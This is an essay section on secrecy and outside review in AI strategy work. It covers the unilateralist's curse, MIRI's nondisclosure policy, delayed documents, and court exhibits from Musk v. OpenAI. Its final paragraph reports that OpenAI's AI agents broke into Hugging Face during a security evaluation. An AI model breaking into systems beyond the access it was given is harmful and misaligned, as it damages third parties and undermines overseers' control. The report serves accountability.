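An author who has considered all this and still favours release should hesitate further if several other people hold the same information and have decided against releasing it. When each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each takes it if their own estimate of its value is positive, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. That person's estimate is likely to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Auctions have a similar problem, since the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

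The effect is easy to calculate. Say that the true value of releasing a document is −1, so that release would do harm. Each holder's estimate is −1 plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A lone holder releases the document only if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.159, or about 0.16. The probability that a given holder keeps quiet is 0.841, so the probability that at least one of N holders releases it is:

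1 − 0.841^N

This comes to 0.58 for five holders and 0.82 for ten. Nobody in the group is selfish or biased, yet with ten holders the harmful release is more likely than not. The same calculation for other true values shows how much depends on the size of the harm:

| True value of release | One holder | Five holders | Ten holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
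| −2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Slightly harmful documents are the most likely to get out, because a small error is enough to make release look worthwhile.

Holders who cannot communicate can compensate by releasing information only if their estimate of its value exceeds a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold for a case where true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold should be 0.54 for each of two holders and 1 for each of four.

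These results assume that all the holders want the same thing and differ only in their estimates, that their errors are independent, and that one release is enough to make the information public. The calculation above also assumes that the document is harmful, with a value of −1, so it cannot show that publishing strategy work is usually a mistake. If the true value were positive, it would be good that one of the holders was likely to release the document.

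Most importantly, the holders in this calculation act without conferring. If five holders vote and follow the majority, the probability of the harmful release falls from 0.58 to about 0.03. If they average their estimates and release only when the average is positive, it falls to about 0.01. Both are below the 0.16 for one person deciding alone. The curse is therefore a reason for an author to talk to the other holders first. If the group's combined estimate is positive, the model gives no reason to withhold the document.

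Conferring works less well when everyone makes the same mistake. If five colleagues share all their assumptions and so make identical errors, they have the same 0.16 chance of releasing the harmful document as one person would, whether they vote or not. The group can reduce that chance only by including someone who thinks differently. The adjusted thresholds are more useful when the holders cannot safely describe the information to one another or do not know who the other holders are. But the members of a strategy team know one another and have already read the memo, so they can confer.

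The same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If the true value of release is +1 and each of five people can veto it without discussion, the probability that at least one will is again 0.58. Conjecture's rule that every member must agree before a secret project becomes less secret gives each member such a veto. Giving many people a veto therefore tends to keep too much private, unless they compare their reasons before they vote.

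Critics have questioned how far to apply the idea in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points to people who did much good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. The post argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage independent action. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. He could not have done so if he had deferred to those colleagues. One possible answer is that the vote should include outsiders. This matters for strategy documents too, because a vote among a company's employees excludes most of the people who would bear the consequences.

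One commenter on the forum post suggested a sensible compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Others replied that history is a poor guide because new technologies increasingly have global and irreversible effects. Armstrong thinks that institutions control the unilateralist's curse in many fields. A chemist can pass a promising malaria drug on to later trials despite signs of side effects, because those trials exist to catch them. He thinks extra caution is necessary where society has no such protection, and in 2016 he gave future AI as an example.

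### Ideas that others would reach anyway

Withholding an idea prevents little harm if the people who would misuse it are about to discover it themselves. The benefit of withholding it depends on the counterfactual effect of publication, which is the difference one publication makes given what others would have found or published anyway. When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews and covers the gradual release that followed and the efforts to reproduce the model. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version, partly to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same.

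Strategists usually need little equipment. Anyone can work out that a company with a lead might use the extra time for safety, and a government with its own analysts has probably reached that idea already. But outsiders cannot deduce a frontier company's measurements of its unreleased models. The claim that others would not soon reach the same ideas is therefore more plausible for confidential facts than for general arguments.

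Shevlane and Dafoe warn against dismissing the risk of publishing on the grounds that the most capable adversary would succeed anyway. Many less capable people might also want to misuse the idea. Publication most helps those who have the skill to apply an idea but not to discover it. For a strategy paper, these might be officials in a small government who could easily put pressure on a particular supplier but didn't know that it mattered.

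They also think that researchers should disregard the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same result, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups hold the same dangerous idea and each publishes because it expects the others to, that expectation comes true. But a single author cannot impose a decision on the whole field. If the other nine groups really are going to publish, an author who stays silent gives up the benefits of criticism and prevents almost nothing. The rule makes most sense where authors can agree on it or at least influence one another.

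The unilateralist's curse is strongest when many people hold the same idea, which is also when one person's silence achieves the least. In the example with a true value of −1, if one of ten holders keeps quiet, the chance that at least one of the other nine releases the document is still 0.79. Anyone who appeals to the curse to justify silence therefore needs to explain why the other holders would keep quiet too.

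### A comparison with invented figures

To see how the benefits and risks might balance, suppose the frontier company is deciding whether to publish its memo. It thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the memo contains a serious error and a 0.5 chance that public readers would find it. Correcting the error in time would be worth 100 points. The expected gain from publishing is:

0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15

The company also puts the chance that somebody would misuse the memo at 0.05 and the harm at 1,000 points. But it believes that most of the likely misusers would find the same ideas anyway, so it attributes only a 0.2 share of the harm to publication. The expected cost is:

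0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10

On these figures the company should publish. If the share that others would not have found on their own is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the cost is 25 and the company should withhold the memo. The cost equals the benefit at 0.3. The company's estimate could easily be wrong by 0.1, because it is guessing what strangers would have thought of without its help.

The choice also depends on what the company counts. Suppose it got the low figure of 0.2 partly by assuming that another company would soon publish the same argument. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, it would have to ignore that prospect and count only what potential misusers would learn in other ways. The share might then rise from 0.2 to 0.5, which would change the answer even though the facts about the memo stayed the same.

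A defender of secrecy can say that the harm from misuse is ten times the value of correcting an error, and that an author should not risk a catastrophe to improve a memo. But that ratio is doubtful when the memo concerns a dangerous race. If the company is wrong to think that it is not speeding up its rival, its own strategy could cause a similar disaster. Valuing the correction at 1,000 points instead of 100 raises the expected gain from 15 to 150.

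Bostrom gives another reason not to assume that losing outside checks does little harm. He suggests that developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about what it can do. If so, outside views are most useful on safety, where insiders are least likely to notice their own mistakes. Strategy authors also get little objective feedback on their work.

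The calculation so far assumes that nobody outside the company can check the memo unless it is published. If the company could show it to a few chosen readers who had a 0.4 chance of finding the error, it would gain 12 of the 15 points without publishing. Publication would then add only 3 points and lose 10. If the chosen readers were so similar to the authors that they had only a 0.1 chance of finding the error, publication would add 12 points and would again be worth the risk.

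## MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy and what came of it

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most of its research results would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. That overlooks companies, which have always kept some results to themselves, but the policy was unusual for a nonprofit.

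The policy covered technical research, not strategy papers. It matters for AI strategy because MIRI's own strategy depended on that research. Soares wrote that MIRI was aiming only at direct progress on alignment and would leave persuasion and field-building to others. To judge this plan, outsiders had to judge whether the research was making progress, but they could see little of it after 2018.

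Soares called the purpose of the research "deconfusion", meaning getting to where people can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought everyone, himself included, was similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

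MIRI had worked on such confusions for years in Agent Foundations, a mathematical programme whose work was mostly published. In 2017 it added new projects that used software as well as mathematics. The most ambitious was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, in which developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce errors. MIRI hoped to find a method that was just as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and direct. Soares said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

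### The reasons and the costs

Soares summarised the case for the policy in five points:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
2. Half-formed ideas would be of little use to other people.
3. Researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they did not have to write up their work or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
4. The insights might help people build more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
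5. Researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and judge its safety later, before anyone released it more widely.

Of MIRI's reasons, only the worry about capabilities and the postponed safety check concern information hazards. The hurry, the half-formed ideas and the time spent on writing would be equally good reasons for a team doing harmless work to stop publishing for a few years. A discreet outsider could have read the work without undermining any of these reasons, although explaining it would have taken some of the researchers' time.

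Soares's argument about danger, like the general argument for withholding, relies on authors being unable to spot their dangerous ideas in advance. He said successful alignment research might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to guard against rounding errors but makes no computation faster. In that case, MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot sort photographs of cats by itself but was central to the development of machine learning. Publishing it could then speed up AI in general. Since nobody could know in advance which kind an insight would turn out to be, he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

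He added that the danger would be smaller if existing deep learning methods were already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. Many of his colleagues thought it at least plausible that AGI was this close, but they disagreed about it, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

The point about thinking freely is psychological. Soares reported that researchers, himself included, flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. This is weak evidence for secrecy, because a retreat differs from an ordinary week in many other ways. In its end-of-year update two years later, MIRI (2020) remarked that small research retreats seemed to lead to unusually productive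 conversations, and attributed much of this to the retreats' novelty and limited length.

His evidence that other people had little use for the ideas may also reflect how poorly MIRI explained them. He kept meeting readers who had deeply misunderstood MIRI's papers, and concluded that they were getting little from the papers. But he also admitted that he and other senior staff had never been good at explaining their work, and that his own academic papers did a poor job of saying what he had been confused about. Better explanations might have helped, but they would have taken time that MIRI wanted to spend on research.

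Soares conceded that the policy had five drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would do less to speed up work elsewhere. It would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Secrecy would also cause social problems and add administrative work. He promised to offset some of the harm to recruitment and was not very worried about helping others less. He expected MIRI to bear the other three drawbacks in full, and called the overall burden substantial.

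Soares thus accepted the loss of outside feedback from the start, though it's unclear how much of that feedback would have been useful if most readers had misunderstood the papers. MIRI expected a net gain because its research would go significantly faster. Soares said he was describing what he believed and not necessarily why, and that his account was not meant to persuade every rational person to do the same.

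### Secrecy among colleagues

A commenter from MIRI's side said that if everyone involved in a project thought it should obviously be public, it should be made public without any bureaucracy. The commenter said the policy was there "to enable researchers, not to annoy them", and expected it to help mainly when researchers felt uneasy about publishing, because it relieved them of pressure to decide too early.

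Even in this mild form, one person with doubts can keep a result private until someone considers whether to publish it. Conjecture's unanimity rule has a similar effect, although the MIRI commenter described an attitude rather than a formal vote.

Jessica Taylor describes much stricter secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She left MIRI in 2017, so her account covers the period before the announcement. She says that MIRI became very secretive that year, after its leaders came to believe that AGI might arrive sooner. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. By her account, MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone with a secret project to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects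 in touch.

Soares remembered it differently. By his account, several researchers wanted to do some closed work and got stuck on what exactly was private. They debated whether a project could keep its list of participants secret, and whether people who revealed their own collaborators would undermine others who preferred not to. He wanted everyone to get back to research, so he told them to come to him if they had trouble. Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She had complained about it and thought MIRI might then have changed it. In his direct reply to her post, Soares said he believed she was truthfully reporting what she recalled, but that he felt misunderstood on several points.

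Other people argued about whether such a rule would make sense. One objected that if MIRI wanted careful people to stay ahead of the rest of the world, it should let them talk to each other without asking permission. Others replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely divide up secrets even among trusted staff, because some leaks are inevitable and this limits the damage. Conjecture's calculation about 30 employees also supports dividing up secrets. Taylor answered that this rule hid only who was working on a secret project, and that their names would tell nobody anything useful about AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was.

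Her objection is persuasive, and the rule would also have damaged MIRI's ability to check its own work. An organisation without outside readers relies completely on colleagues, who can't criticise a project they don't know about. The executive who connected people would have had to guess which colleagues might spot an error.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose public research MIRI had supported, defended MIRI in the discussion of Taylor's post. She pointed out that it had certainly produced some valuable public work, which she counted as some evidence against it being deeply unhealthy. This evidence is limited, because a group can do good public work and still handle its secret projects badly.

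### Money without published results

Soares had predicted that secrecy would make it harder to raise money. But in February 2020, 15 months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a two-year grant of $7,703,750 for MIRI's general support. MIRI (2020) called it its largest grant to date. Together with about $1.06 million still due from a 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of the budgets MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021.

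Open Philanthropy published only a few sentences about its reasons for the grant. It saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and it set the amount by aggregating the judgements of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. It had organised a technical review of MIRI's research some years before, but this time it gave no assessment of the unpublished projects. Outsiders could learn that a group of informed people had collectively supported giving MIRI about $7.7 million, but they couldn't tell whether any committee member had seen the secret work or whether the members were mostly relying on MIRI's reputation.

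Other funders gave less. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000. By December, MIRI had received about $6.4 million in 2020. Over two-thirds of it, $4.38 million, came from Open Philanthropy, with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million.

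Secrecy therefore didn't stop MIRI from raising money in the first two years. But MIRI might have raised more if it had published, and it was unusual in having a well-informed, generous funder. The policy probably reduced donations more among small donors, who had no committee of their own and could only trust MIRI or follow Open Philanthropy.

### The 2020 failure statement

In 2018 Soares wrote of the new projects that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but also disappointment with the concrete results. In the 2020 update, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, the search for new foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

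Soares gave three possible causes for the failure: MIRI might have carried out the project badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He didn't know which. Part of the reason for giving up was that the work was moving too slowly given how soon he thought AGI might come. Some researchers left MIRI, some moved to other experiments and some tried to rescue the original projects. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory.

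MIRI still published some research. In the same update, it listed a good deal of public work from 2020, including Kosoy's research with Alex Appel on how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. But it added that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default and that the public part was not representative of the whole, so readers could not tell from the published papers how the main effort was going.

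MIRI was candid in saying that the project had failed, and many organisations would have quietly stopped mentioning it. But other researchers did not learn which approaches MIRI had tried or where each one had failed. MIRI may still have had reason to withhold these details even after the project failed, because an idea that fails to make AI controllable may help to make it more capable, and some of the staff had not given up.

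### How the policy faded

MIRI appears never to have announced an end to the policy. In 2021 and 2022 it spent much of its time looking for better plans and writing up its general views for the public, but some confidentiality continued. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* is a public conversation with Kwa, who worked there from September 2022 to September 2023, at first in a team of three with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. Soares said that the team's information-sharing agreement left privacy decisions to Hebbar rather than to Soares himself, and that he had tried to explain this to the whole team but might not have succeeded. Someone else had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people, which is plausible if they were unsure whose permission they needed.

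In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy. It now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it prioritized persuading governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In an early 2024 update explaining the change, MIRI described candid communication as a good default and said that it was expanding its research team partly to communicate results better. The update did not mention the nondisclosure policy.

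Later in 2024 MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team. Abram Demski, one of its members, wrote about the secrecy in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He still thought some work should be secret, roughly work on dangerous capabilities, but he felt somewhat burned out by highly secretive research and found it hard to see how it could do any good. The idea at MIRI had always been that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, and he never found out what. In 2018 Soares had listed several options, including release to the public or to selected groups, and left the choice to MIRI's future staff, who would know more.

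Demski also thought that secretive research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback loops of public research. He noted that some people at MIRI believed the opposite. His experience gives his view some weight, but it was still an impression, as was Soares's prediction of a speed-up.

In late 2025, a reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a concrete list of outputs and budgets for the last several years. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say how many hours they had taken, what kind of projects they were and whether they were still running. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that fear of speeding up AI was why MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier, but was not why it gave no exhaustive list. MIRI wanted to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working,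 without justifying every one, and he said donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less.

The reader had wrongly assumed that information hazards explained the missing list. A policy of withholding dangerous results can lead outsiders to assume that danger is the reason for all of an organisation's silence, even when the organisation doesn't claim this.

Asked which projects had succeeded, Sabien said that in his opinion the Agent Foundations research and MIRI's 2025 book were great successes. He called a large, speculative research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had resulted in essentially nothing. He dated this push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant the last phase of the projects begun in 2017 or the attempts to rescue them. He also said that people at MIRI seemed pretty well calibrated about their plans, meaning that the chances of success they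 gave roughly matched how often the plans worked. Good calibration would be a very good reason to fund an organisation that keeps its reasoning private, but to check it a donor would need a dated list of the predictions and their outcomes, which Sabien did not offer.

By 2026 the policy mattered much less, though no one had formally withdrawn it. The projects that had prompted it were over or much smaller, and MIRI now worked mainly on advocacy and governance research, which is useful only if it reaches the public. Barnett and Scher's long list of research questions, published with a request for corrections, is part of this newer work.

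### The dispute over what donors knew

Some donors later felt that MIRI's leaders should have told them sooner how little hope they had. The argument intensified after a 2023 podcast interview in which Yudkowsky talked about his past expectations. One donor, who had given more than $100,000, complained that Yudkowsky had no workable plan for alignment and had gone on living off donations. A more moderate critic of MIRI's silence took the interview to mean that Yudkowsky had known since 2015 that he had no such plan and had not shared this until 2022, when he published an essay about facing likely extinction with dignity.

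Another participant rejected both versions, arguing that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a workable plan, so he had no sudden discovery to hide, and that the interview didn't describe one. This participant also thought the donor's complaint amounted to accusing Yudkowsky of a scam, and that MIRI had not committed one.

MIRI's public statements mostly support the defence, because its leaders voiced their pessimism well before 2022. In December 2020 MIRI told donors that its main project had largely failed and that its research leadership was pessimistic about most other approaches. It held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case once it had firmer plans, though it still welcomed donations. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote publicly that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

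The critics have a better case about the years just before. In 2018 Soares told potential recruits that he and several colleagues saw the work as having "a significant chance of boosting humanity's survival odds". He may have been sincere, and people can be hopeful about a project while being gloomy about the world. But a donor who read this in 2019 could not examine the research and judge for themselves. If hopes inside MIRI fell before December 2020, only MIRI could have told its donors. The disappointment it reported in December 2019 was only a mild warning, and it came two months before Open Philanthropy recommended the largest grant in MIRI's history.

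The moderate critic thought MIRI was not to blame, partly because it had a clear policy of not sharing information by default. This stretches the policy too far, because what MIRI had announced it would withhold was research results. It could have published its leaders' estimate of the project's chances every six months without revealing any technical ideas, and donors would then have known when the leaders began to lose hope.

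### One failure and nothing to compare it with

When MIRI announced the policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. The main data so far is that a secretive research programme failed. Most research this ambitious fails anyway, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was the cause.

Some invented figures show how little one failure can prove. Say that programmes like MIRI's fail 90% of the time when their researchers publish as they go. Someone gives a probability of 0.5 to the idea that secrecy raises the failure rate to 95%, and otherwise thinks that it makes no difference. After one secret programme fails, the probability that secrecy is harmful becomes:

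(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The failure has hardly changed anything. A success would have been much more informative, because it would have reduced the probability to about 0.33.

The closest available comparison is MIRI's own earlier work. Sabien judged the mostly public Agent Foundations research a great success and the later push almost worthless. But the two had different aims, and building a rival to gradient descent is probably harder than publishing influential mathematics. Sabien also praised Agent Foundations because its ideas had become foundational to other people's discussions of agency. Ideas that stay inside an organisation can't do this however good they are, so his standard favours public work.

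It is also unclear whether the policy prevented any harm. Soares thought the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already near AGI. MIRI has said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which suggests that the world was closer to that case. In hindsight, publishing MIRI's alternative to those methods would probably have had little influence on the race. But Soares could not have known this in 2018, and some unpublished idea may have been more useful to AI developers than the project as a whole.

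Whether secrecy contributed to the failure depends on which of Soares's three causes was responsible. If the theory was flawed, the question is whether an outside mathematician could have seen the flaw in 2018. If MIRI carried out the project badly, an engineer from another organisation might have noticed. If the problem was too hard, outside readers could at most have persuaded MIRI to stop earlier. Deciding among these would require the project's notes and code, which MIRI has kept private.

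## How much AI strategy reasoning goes without outside review

Nobody appears to have measured how much AI strategy work goes without outside review, either across the field or at a single company. The evidence comes from remarks by people in the field, documents that their authors released late, court exhibits and leaks. When MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, it announced the change, so donors knew that some work was being withheld. Most organisations that do AI strategy work have made no such announcement.

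### Documents, hours and decisions

Anyone measuring how much AI strategy reasoning goes without outside review would first have to choose whether to count documents, hours of work or decisions. Suppose a strategy team writes 50 documents in a year and outsiders review five of them, so 90% of the documents go without outside review. The five are reports that took 400 hours each, and the other 45 are memos that took 20 hours each. The memos then account for 900 of the team's 2,900 hours, so the unreviewed share by hours is 31%. If the team's employer made four major decisions that year and based three of them on the memos, the share by decisions is 75%.

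Unreviewed strategy reasoning can be measured in decisions, hours or documents. Decisions matter most, because a mistake in a memo that nobody acts on does little harm, but they are also the hardest to count. An executive may have made up her mind in conversation before anyone wrote a memo, and a single page may influence several decisions. Hours are nearly as hard to count from outside. Documents are easier because they have dates and authors, but counting them gives a ten-line email the same weight as a book.

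The number of unpublished documents is also a poor measure of how much reasoning goes without outside review, because outsiders may have read a private draft closely. Some published papers may have had no careful readers, as Wei Dai suspected of his own posts. An accurate count would require records of who read each document, which organisations seldom keep even for themselves.

### What people in the field knew

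In 2019, a commenter reported second-hand that a "fair bit" of strategy discussion took place in private documents at the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. The commenter had no access to those documents and guessed from the acknowledgements that Rozendal and colleagues had little access either. One of the three authors confirmed this. That author knew about the draft-sharing network but still hoped to find out how much explicit strategy research was going on in private, "rather than just people talking and sharing implicit models".

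If an organisation's strategists mostly talk rather than write, it may have few hidden documents and still a great deal of unreviewed reasoning. A critic who obtained all its files would find decisions without the arguments for them. Even people who had just written a long post about strategy research did not know whether they were missing hidden documents or reasoning that was never written down.

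About four years later, another forum user asked whether independent safety researchers were becoming ineffective because the leading organisations no longer shared their work. The user hoped that prominent people had discussed global AI strategy at length, but could find little trace of such discussions and saw no reason why sharing the conclusions would be dangerous. An outsider cannot tell whether the discussions happened in private or never happened.

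### Two documents that came out late

Eric Drexler's work on AI services was one of the private documents of that period. Drexler says he wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as a series of "widely-read Google Docs", which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute published the collected version in January 2019, about two years after he shared the oldest parts and about two months after he shared the newest.

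Drexler's delay in writing up his ideas seems to have come from procrastination and, earlier on, a fear of sounding eccentric. He gives no sign in his preface that he thought the material dangerous. He apologises there for inconsistent terminology and missing credits, and says he preferred to share the text "without months of further delay". In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said he had only just written up developed versions of ideas he had put off for decades. He also said that for years one could talk about nanotechnology, the subject that made him famous, but not about advanced AI, and that the reverse was now true.

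Drexler's drafts were private, but other people did review them. He told the conference audience that he had given similar talks at OpenAI, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and at the Future of Humanity Institute. Tobias Baumann, who writes about reducing future suffering, read a version in 2017 and wrote a summary with criticisms. Baumann thought people should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's texts implied, and he was "fairly sceptical" of Drexler's claim that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. He did not post the summary until May 2020, as *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (Baumann 2020), so anyone counting published reviews of Drexler's work before then would have missed it.

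More criticism followed within days of publication. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. He had talked with Drexler several times over the previous months and changed his summary in response to Drexler's comments. A bibliography that Pablo (2022) edited on the Effective Altruism Forum lists this response and several others, including a summary that Rohin Shah posted on 8 January 2019.

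Because the text was published instead of staying in Google Docs, readers can also compare what Drexler wrote at the time with his later assessment of it. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judges that his abstract model of AI development has held up quite well, although language models turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

MIRI kept one of its own documents private for four and a half years. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes what an organisation would need to build AGI safely. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017, according to the editor's note in MIRI's copy, and MIRI released it on 30 May 2022.

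In a 2017 public summary of its strategy, MIRI said it believed no existing AI project met all the conditions for an adequate project, but it left out most of its reasoning. It listed the conditions in one sentence, including strong security, trustworthy leadership and "research closure" (roughly, the ability to keep discoveries inside the project), and promised to say more about them later. A donor in 2018 could therefore read that MIRI considered every AI company inadequate, but could not see its standards in any detail.

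Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained the delay in the comments. Some staff had wanted to release the document for years, but they repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with. He eventually suggested publishing the draft almost unedited. MIRI's leaders also had more time to share their views because they were no longer focused on their own research, and they had come to think that candid discussion would improve humanity's chances. One reader praised MIRI for publishing something it had originally felt it couldn't, but the obstacle Bensinger described was the difficulty of revising the draft. He did not say whether anyone at MIRI had thought the document dangerous in 2017.

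Readers responded with thanks, requests and objections. Thomas Kwa, who began working at MIRI a few months later, said he now understood much more of MIRI's strategic picture. He asked for any other similarly important documents, so that people could see exactly where MIRI and its more optimistic critics disagreed. Another commenter disliked secrecy in general, arguing that it encourages groupthink and that each additional person who understands a plan might notice that it is stupid.

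Some of the objections concerned the argument itself. Yudkowsky had guessed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, would have the resources for a moderately good AGI project. A reader replied that the NSA does well at tasks where success is obvious, such as breaking into a particular router, and that its managers could not tell good AI research from bluffing. Someone else pointed out that even a project with excellent security can lose its secrets when researchers leave to join or start a competitor. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic the year before. Neither objection required inside knowledge, so an outside reader could have raised both in 2017.

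### What a lawsuit turned up

AI companies rarely release old strategy documents voluntarily, but a court can force them to. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has produced the largest such collection in the AI industry. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, claimed that OpenAI's leaders had misled him about keeping it a nonprofit. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* describes emails, texts and notes from meetings that determined the company's future. The trial exhibits released in April 2026 include a June 2015 email in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sets out a five-part plan for an AI laboratory.

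The most awkward exhibit was the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hardly anyone could have asked to review it, since, according to The Wall Street Journal, nobody knew it existed until January 2026. In 2017 OpenAI was publicly a nonprofit, and its leaders were discussing whether it should remain one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that in September a colleague, Shivon Zilis, told Musk by email that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Two months later, Brockman wrote in a private note that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit. He added: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose.)

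Musk's lawyer saw the January ruling, which quoted this note, as confirming "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given false assurances. The note could also mean, more innocently, that Brockman was reluctant to make a promise he might have to break. In her email, Zilis passed on a preference, which is weaker than a promise. Brockman testified at the trial that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

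Another entry suggests that money was on Brockman's mind. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he asked himself that question only days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. This doesn't prove that he favoured a for-profit company to enrich himself, but it is a motive that an outside reviewer in 2017 would have wanted to know about, and that an author is unlikely to include in a memo for other people.

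OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore did not settle what the journal proves or whether OpenAI's leaders had deceived him. A lawsuit can make private reasoning public without anyone reaching a judgement on it.

Court exhibits are also a poor sample of a company's internal reasoning. Lawyers ask for documents that bear on their claims and show the jury the ones that help their side. The Musk case was about promises and money, so neither side had much reason to present OpenAI's estimates of how quickly rivals were advancing. Discovery also reaches only people and organisations involved in a lawsuit, and no comparable case has made public the files of a research nonprofit that works on AI strategy.

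### Leaks and limits on staff

People who leak documents tend to choose ones that will make news. The leaked memos by Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's revenue chief were embarrassing, but they reveal little about how the companies decide when a system is too dangerous to release. Journalists have less reason to publish a dull memo on that subject, even though it would be far more useful to critics.

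Internal documents can match what a company says in public. Leopold Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document, for example, gave a planning date for AGI that, according to Zvi, OpenAI had already made public. Outsiders lacked the rest of the document, including whatever Aschenbrenner proposed to do about safety and security before that date. He shared it to get outside review, and he says OpenAI gave sharing it as one of the reasons for firing him.

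His case shows that an employer can prevent outside review even when the author wants it. Contracts can do this during and after a job, and so can internal rules like Conjecture's.

These limits also make leaks a misleading measure of how much a company hides. A company with no leaks may have little to hide, or it may have loyal employees and strict contracts, so it may well be more secretive than a company with ten leaked memos.

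### The pauses and a shelved release in 2026

OpenAI gave public reasons for some of its most important decisions in 2026. In July, during a security evaluation, a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood published their own investigations. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In a September post, *Path to Astra*, it described holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

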